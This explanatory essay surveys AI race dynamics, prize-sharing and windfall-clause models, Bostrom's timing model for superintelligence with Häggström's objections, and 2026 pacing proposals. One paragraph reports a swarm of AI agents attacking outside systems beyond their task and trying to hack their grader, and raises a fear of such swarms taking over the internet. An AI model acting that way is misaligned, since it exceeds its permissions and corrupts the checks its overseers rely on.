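*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that help competing companies keep up their safety standards. The paper asks companies to stop competing at the expense of safety, not to stop competing altogether. The right-hand column shows where each factor appears in the two-developer example when *V* is 1 and the loser gets 0.2*V*.

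| Factor | What it means | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the other to be careful | A probability, *p* |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both are careful | 1.60 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs little | 1.08 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains little | 1.80 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both race | 1.28 |

A developer should be careful if

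*p* × 1.60 + (1 − *p*) × 1.08 > *p* × 1.80 + (1 − *p*) × 1.28

The left side is 0.2 lower at every value of *p*, so trust makes no difference here. A developer does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. Trust matters when each side would be careful if it expected the other to be, such as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change before trust can matter.

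A payment from the winner to the loser can do that. If the winner gives the loser 22 percent of its gain, the payoff from being careful alone rises to 1.28 and the payoff from racing alone falls to 1.60, which closes the gap. The percentage must be slightly higher for larger gains, but in this example a third is always enough.

Askell and colleagues also warn that companies can make cooperation harder than it needs to be through an unjustified focus on beating a rival instead of doing well, or by believing that their interests conflict more than they do. Hostile talk can make such beliefs come true, because each side loses trust when it sees the other losing trust. They also acknowledge that being first may bring little advantage, because later companies can build on the leader's research. Companies would then have less reason to cut back on safety.

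Promises between companies work better when somebody can punish those who break them. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. This promise could matter a great deal, but OpenAI did not name anyone outside the company to judge whether a rival qualifies.

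### How much of the prize the loser needs

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* works out how evenly rivals would have to divide the prize to stop a reckless race. In its model, the developer that deploys first pays a cost *I* and gets most of a prize *V*. The other gets a share *S* of the prize. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise each developer loses *D*. That loss cancels out of the choice between leading and following, so a developer prefers to lead once

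*V* > *I* / (π × (1 − 2*S*))

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each developer 100. If the second developer gets none of the prize, each prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than 12.5. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If the prize is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 14, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 as the follower.

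| Second developer's share of the whole prize | Prize at which developers rush to lead | Prize at which leading is worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | never | 75 |

The suicide region disappears when the second developer gets 40 percent of the prize, or two thirds as much as the winner. At that share, deployment also matches what is best for the two developers together. If a catastrophe were ten times as harmful, the required share would be 49 percent. A fixed share that seems generous for a modest danger may therefore be too small for a grave one. If the second developer gets less than half, a large enough prize still makes developers rush to lead.

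Sharing the prize doesn't remove the incentive to race for a developer that distrusts its rival's safety work. Suppose it thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Deploying first cuts its expected loss from a catastrophe by 10, which covers the full cost of deployment. It would deploy first even if the prize were worthless, so an even split would not change its decision. To let its rival go first, it would need evidence that the rival's AI was safer than it thought, or a way to make that AI safer.

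The paper recommends combining shared prizes with monitoring. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from deploying, the leader can take its time. Near the end of the race, though, a country that learns from monitoring that it is about to lose might panic and rush out an unsafe system, unless it expects a reasonable share of the prize.

### Whether a winner would keep its promise

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains from winning the race is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes, not necessarily to rivals. This would still weaken the incentive to race, because a company that values those causes loses less when another company wins.

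*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Its formulas give the figures below for two companies that know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A payoff of 1 is what a company gets if it is certain to win, with no danger and no pledge.

| Share of profits pledged | Risk if a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the company | Company's payoff | Risk if a donated dollar is worth 20 cents | Company's payoff |
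|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.68 | 31% | 0.16 |

If companies care about the causes their profits would fund, pledging to give away half of those profits more than doubles their expected payoff, because they are much more likely to survive and they benefit no matter which company wins. If they care little about the causes, neither pledge is worth making. The choice of causes therefore matters almost as much as the size of the pledge. Curing diseases may appeal to every company, while a fund controlled by one company's government may not.

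Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join the agreement when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up an advantage by signing early. However, this would also let any one company block the agreement by refusing to sign.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the pledge, because a company that won the race might become powerful enough to defy the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that companies gain so much from a believable promise that they have a strong incentive to find a way to make one. But that incentive doesn't guarantee that they can. The pledge costs a company almost nothing while huge profits seem unlikely, and the temptation to break it would be greatest once those profits arrived and the company had to honor it.

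Before anyone wins the race, companies could hand over something of value, such as shares given to an independent fund. The fund's income would then rise with the winner's profits without the winner having to make a new decision. This would work only if the winner could not ignore the law, so a windfall clause can divide profits much more reliably than it can prevent domination.

### Sharing benefits between countries

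Countries face the same problem without a court above them. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from technologies such as advanced AI. They contrast a family of London surgeons, who kept their forceps for difficult births secret for more than a century while other doctors' patients died, with Volvo, which developed the modern seat belt in 1959 and let every carmaker use it for free. The paper does not settle how countries should share AI's benefits, and a moral claim alone gives a rival little assurance.

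Growth would at least make it affordable to share wealth widely. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculate that giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year from 5 percent of world output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. Reaching that size would take a little over 40 years at 10 percent annual growth. They argue that at that level of wealth, the most important thing is to make sure the winner gives at least something.

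They also think an agreement to share could appeal to selfish countries while nobody knows who will win, because it works like insurance. Each country gives up part of a fortune it might win in return for protection if it loses. The agreement is most attractive before anyone has a clear lead, since a country confident of winning has less reason to insure itself.

Fairness is another reason to share the gains with countries that aren't racing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk, so she should receive part of the benefit. Giving her a share would be right, but it would not slow the race, because it leaves the leading rivals' payoffs almost unchanged.

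A treaty could make benefits depend on following its rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes sharing AI resources with countries that sign and restricting trade in AI products with those that don't follow the rules. Leading countries might agree because sharing would win them customers. The threat of lost trade should work well on a country that needs foreign chips or models. It would do less to restrain a country that was about to become self-sufficient, which others would fear most.

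Whether sharing adds to the danger depends on what countries share. A foreign clinic can use a medicine or a cheap AI service without learning how to build a more powerful model. Handing over the model would raise the loser's share much further, but the loser could also remove the model's protections or use it to rejoin the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing the same resources among more competitors makes a catastrophe more likely.

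*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that would give countries legitimate access to advanced AI. Falling behind would then harm a country less, which should weaken its reason to race. But if the body built its own models alongside everyone else's, it could become another competitor. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) tries to avoid this with a single joint project and a worldwide moratorium. Members would share the benefits, and the project might have to select its researchers carefully to prevent misuse. The project could end the race between its members, but only if they trusted one another enough to give up their own projects.

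Sharing safety methods requires less trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of techniques that stop AI from copying or improving itself without human approval. Countries could share these if doing so lowered the danger for everyone and revealed no commercial or military secrets. Rivals have already reached narrow agreements of this kind. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

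Sharing safety methods can reduce the distrust that would remain even if countries split the gains from AI evenly, though it doesn't make the split itself more even. A country that has tested its rival's safeguards has less reason to think it must deploy first to protect everyone from the rival's AI. The benefit could disappear if developers used the safer methods to build AI faster, so countries would also have to agree on how much of the added safety to keep.

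## What a slower pace costs in delayed benefits and buys in safety

Slowing AI down gives researchers time to make it safer, but it also delays medicines and higher incomes for people alive now. About 62 million people die each year, and better AI might prevent many such deaths. A delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe enough to outweigh the harm of waiting.

### Launching now or never

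In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that failure would kill everyone at once, and that success would let medicine keep everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

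Suppose people can expect to live another 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, 40 if there is no launch, and none if it fails. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent. That limit is much lower if success adds far fewer years.

| Years left after success | Highest acceptable risk | If life is also twice as good |
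|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 48 | 17% | 58% |

In the bottom row, AI adds eight years of life, roughly what people would gain if medicine halved the death rate at every age. The 97 percent limit therefore depends on AI stopping ageing, which no treatment has come close to doing. Jones's limits are lower mainly because he assumes AI would double life expectancy rather than multiply it by 35, and because he gives less weight to later years.

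Bostrom accepts that people don't value every extra year equally. Few, for example, would agree to a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a risk aversion measure of 0.26 from health economics, which applies to years of life instead of consumption. On its own, this lowers the limit only from 97 percent to about 93 percent, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

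### Why moderate progress justifies the longest waits

People can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the mortality rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table uses this formula to give the best wait in years. Each column shows how much of the remaining risk a year of safety research removes.

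| Risk if launched now | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The longest waits in each of the lower three rows come at moderate rates of progress. Suppose the risk today is 50 percent. If research removes 1 percent of that risk a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If research removes 90 percent of the risk a year, the risk falls to 0.5 percent in two years, and waiting longer can reduce it very little. At 10 percent a year, the first year removes five percentage points, and each of the next several years still lowers the risk enough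 to outweigh the deaths from waiting.

Discounting the future usually lengthens the best wait, because centuries of extra life then count for less while the risk of dying soon still counts almost in full. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best wait from 8.8 years to 15.3. Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after success would be much better than life now, because impatient people then lose more by waiting.

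The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost five years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, many of whom are old or ill, favours an earlier launch.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

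Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can't study it before it exists. Once they have it, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A pause after the system exists but just before launch would therefore add the most safety per month. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is best to speed up the earlier stage to reach that point sooner.

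He also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that depends on safety tests. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 10 percent or an 80 percent risk, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk. The chance that the risk is 10 percent rises to 82 percent after one pass and 95 percent after two. If the system fails the first test, that chance falls to 11 percent. Tests this crude can identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

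The advice to hurry depends on the danger starting only when a model is launched. If training or testing a powerful model can already cause a catastrophe, some of the risk would come before the planned pause.

### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He objects that Bostrom's model can favour an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk. The basic version does so only if waiting would remove less than 0.1 percent of the remaining risk a year. Häggström also raises more fundamental objections.

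The model leaves out people not yet born, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to debates about extinction. Counting them could change the answer completely. Suppose humanity could otherwise survive for a million years. A century's delay would use up 0.01 percent of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points.

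Bostrom says that his paper considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He also acknowledges his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile when future people count. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when there may not be time for later work. The restriction is legitimate in a theoretical paper, but it means the results can't guide a government that cares about future generations.

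Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. If people were asked what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would reject the whole idea. The paper suggests that such answers may reflect different beliefs about the danger, concern for grandchildren, or a misunderstanding of one's own interests. Häggström thinks acting on the calculation anyway would be paternalistic. His objection is strong because nobody has shown that people would change their minds if they understood the model.

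The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas a few developers could decide for everyone to launch superintelligence. Häggström thinks they should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. A defender of early launch could answer that nobody asked the people who would die during a delay either, but a majority could end a pause at any time, while a failed launch would be irreversible.

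Bostrom does not present the model as a policy recommendation. He warns that nobody controls the launch date and that a badly designed pause could make matters worse. Häggström suspects that readers in power will remember the calculation without these caveats.

### What existing models could do during a pause

A pause on more capable models would not have to stop people using the models they already have. Hospitals could keep adding AI to breast screening, clinics could make better use of tools like AI Consult, and Insilico could finish testing rentosertib. Firms could keep reorganising their work around AI. Only the benefits that need stronger models would have to wait, such as the virtual biologist Amodei describes or treatments for ageing that only such a system could find.

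Counting every benefit of future AI as lost to a delay therefore overstates the harm. In an invented example, stronger AI would eventually prevent 100,000 deaths a year in one country. The table shows how many deaths a two-year pause would cause in this case.

| Assumption | Deaths caused by the pause |
|---|---|
| All the benefits need stronger AI | 200,000 |
| Existing AI could prevent 30,000 of the deaths a year | 140,000 |
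| In addition, half of the remaining benefits would be stuck for two years waiting for clinical trials anyway | 70,000 |

The bottom row reflects a general feature of weak links. Delaying a step doesn't delay the benefits if the next step isn't ready for its results. A pause would delay benefits much more if stronger AI could design better trials, or if the pause led investors to stop paying for existing services too.

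The effects of a pause also depend on how developers use their computing power during it. In Gan's models, a developer normally uses 45 percent of it to serve customers, 50 percent to improve capabilities and 5 percent for safety research. If developers used all of it to serve customers, customers would have 2.2 times as much. If they moved the capabilities share to safety research instead, customers would have the same amount as before and the pause would provide more protection.

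Medical progress from existing tools would also make a longer wait worthwhile. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20 percent risk that falls by a fifth each year, the best wait would rise from 3.2 years to 6.2 if that progress halved mortality. In his own example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then be no worse for them than waiting about ten years is now.

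He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because treatments need trials and must then reach patients. The evidence so far supports him. AI alerts may have saved lives in one Taiwanese trial, but nothing suggests that existing models will soon halve mortality. Existing models reduce the harm a short pause would do, but they don't eliminate it.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

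A government that slows AI development might want to promise its citizens that the danger will stay low and the delay will be short. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a government can keep both promises. That depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

As in his racing model, AI developed at full speed goes from automating its own engineering to surpassing human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The government limits the combined risk from three companies to about 5 percent a month and delays each advance by at most 12 months, so the transition can take up to 30 months.

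Without any protection, the final model's danger would be 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve that danger almost six times (2^5.8 is about 57). With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. But if research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy could keep both promises.

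One policy that works is to spend a year on safety research alone and then repeat the full-speed path. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year, so after the wait a developer needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match the original pace, and it puts the rest into safety research. The table compares this policy with a less demanding version for a government that has better evidence about safety research. A productivity of 1 is Gan's main assumption.

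| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then a mix of safety and customer services | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

The stricter policy would feel worse than a 13 percent loss sounds. Customers get no services for 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because AI services become far more valuable later. A clinic that relied on the developer's model would lose it for two and a half years, and the calculation doesn't count any deaths that resulted. The second policy is much easier to defend, and the difference between the two policies' losses shows how valuable it would be to measure what safety research achieves.

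All of these inputs are judgments. Gan again takes some from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the rest himself. The reasoning about what a government can promise holds for other numbers, but the 8 percent is not a forecast.

The monthly limit alone still allows a high total risk. A hazard of 5 percent a month adds up to a 77 percent risk over 30 months. The policies in the table have a much lower total risk only because the hazard stays well below the limit for most of that time.

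Slowing down can even be harmful if researchers learn nothing from it. In one version, the developer cuts its capabilities research so much that the period lasts 30 months, but safety research produces no protection. The risk rises by 5.4 percentage points because people live with dangerous models for longer.

Gan also tests whether a one-year pause should come early or late. Under his main assumptions, a pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk by 60 points. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge became useless, starting in the tenth month would be best, but it would lower the risk by only three points more than pausing at once. This gives limited support to Bostrom's advice to pause late.

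A developer could also do more safety research without slowing down. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving computing power from customers to safety research early in the period lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when it starts lower. This delays no advances, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services over the 18-month period. Whether it would be better to take the computing power from capabilities research depends partly on how its chips can be used when that research ends. If they can serve customers immediately, finishing late means a large loss of services, so the computing power should come from customers first. If they can't, the loss from delay is smaller, and some of the computing power should come from capabilities research too.

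### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A government could also adjust its limits as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that people learn about both by using it more widely and by waiting. If an AI system managed patients' medicines, for example, using it in 1,000 clinics instead of 10 would reveal rare mistakes sooner, but slow kidney damage might take two years to appear no matter how many clinics took part.

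In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, expansion is irreversible, and the company knows at least as much as the government. The company also has too much reason to expand, because it either bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. They find that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the government sets the limit at the largest scale it would choose itself given the evidence it has, then changes it as new evidence arrives. Below the limit, the company can do as it likes.

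This rule gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, which is that society does at least as well as if the government ran the technology directly, whatever the company knows. A company that prefers to expand will stay below the limit only if it has learned something worrying, and its caution then helps everyone. Among rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the government would never have a reason to abandon later. A tax on expansion could instead make the company stop too early.

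Utah's acne pilot works similarly, with the state relaxing its checks as the number of prescriptions grows. But the state counts only prescriptions, so the pilot could expand before slow-developing side effects appear. The model has a larger gap for the most advanced AI. It includes only one company, so it doesn't show how to set a limit when a rival in another country can ignore it.

### What people proposed and agreed in 2026

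In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing the leading American companies, which Gan summarises.

| Option | The group's example | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements for a time and use all computing power to serve customers | | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each job is for |
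| Let developers use only older models in AI research | Models at least nine months old | Which models researchers use |
| Cap the risk each company creates | 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors | The risk itself |

The second option would leave at most 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable. The last option allows a lot of risk, even though it sounds strict. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent.

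In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which links to a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains in the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training altogether. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

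Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but that today's models provide plenty of evidence. He and Bostrom agree that time is most valuable when researchers have the right systems to study, but Amodei thinks they already have them. The swarm incident supports his view, because it suggests that models can do damage before anyone decides to launch a superintelligence.

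He also describes the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A two-year delay would change his forecast for curing most major diseases from 5 to 10 years to 7 to 12.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has promised to do this whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

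On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though it mentions that laws may follow. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

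In Gan's model of three racing labs, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would respond by putting three quarters of their computing power into capabilities instead of half, which would cancel part of the safety gain. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

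These figures depend on the same assumed numbers as Gan's other results, and the model can't be used to judge how well the audits would work. An auditor who found a serious fault before release could prevent a disaster that the model doesn't include. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find, so a rival would learn little about whether it was safe to slow down.

### How countries could check one another

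Any agreement between countries needs a way to catch cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity. Companies that rent out computing power can also tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Safety research is much harder to tell from capabilities research, since the same experiment can serve both. A complete pause on training would therefore be easier to check than a rule about how computing power is split between the two, and a limit on risk would be the hardest to check.

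Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This would be simple to check, but shutting down the machines would also take AI away from the people who use it now. If the centres kept running existing services, inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing, and governments may not let a rival look that closely.

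Inspectors would also have trouble finding small secret projects or better training methods, which don't require a new building. Each side would have to judge whether the largest project inspectors could miss was big enough to change who was ahead.

Access alone doesn't settle such doubts. Anthropic let METR study its internal data but kept most of the key evidence out of the public report, and a country would have even stronger reasons to keep that kind of evidence from a military rival. Countries might avoid this problem by letting inspectors report only whether a limit had been broken, but each country would then have to trust the inspectors.

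President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (October 2, 2026).

### Lost benefits, entrenched companies and a lost lead

The strongest objection to slowing down is that people will die waiting for treatments. Supporters of a slower pace can reply that a catastrophe would end those benefits permanently, and that existing models can provide some of them in the meantime. That reply is good if the risk is high and the delay is only a year or two. It is much weaker if the risk is already low, because in Bostrom's basic model a 5 percent risk justifies waiting only if safety research removes a large share of that risk every year.

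Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people refuse another one when it matters. Rules could add paperwork without lowering the danger, or exempt the military and move the most dangerous work there. A pause meant to be short could become permanent. An expiry date and limits that respond to evidence would reduce some of these problems but would not stop work from moving to the military.

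Another worry is that progress might surge after a pause, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the developer returns with more computing power and spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about 13 months raises the risk instead. The result assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger per month. If haste made developers more careless, the surge could be worse than steady progress.

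Other critics suspect that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. The suspicion is reasonable, because a common limit on speed would delay everyone equally and so keep the leader in front. Rivals that meet regularly to set standards could also find it easier to agree on prices. Gan argues that competition authorities can treat a limit on research differently from an agreement on prices or output. Having a government set the limit instead of the companies would help, as would applying it only to the most powerful models, so that smaller companies could keep improving theirs.

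The fear of losing the lead to China is the hardest to answer. Amodei says developers could gain time through coordinated pacing without giving up the American lead. But the AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped completely. American companies could therefore delay by roughly a year on their own, but Amodei wants a year or two. If the safety work took two years and China didn't slow down as well, the companies would have to choose after the first year between keeping their lead and finishing the work.
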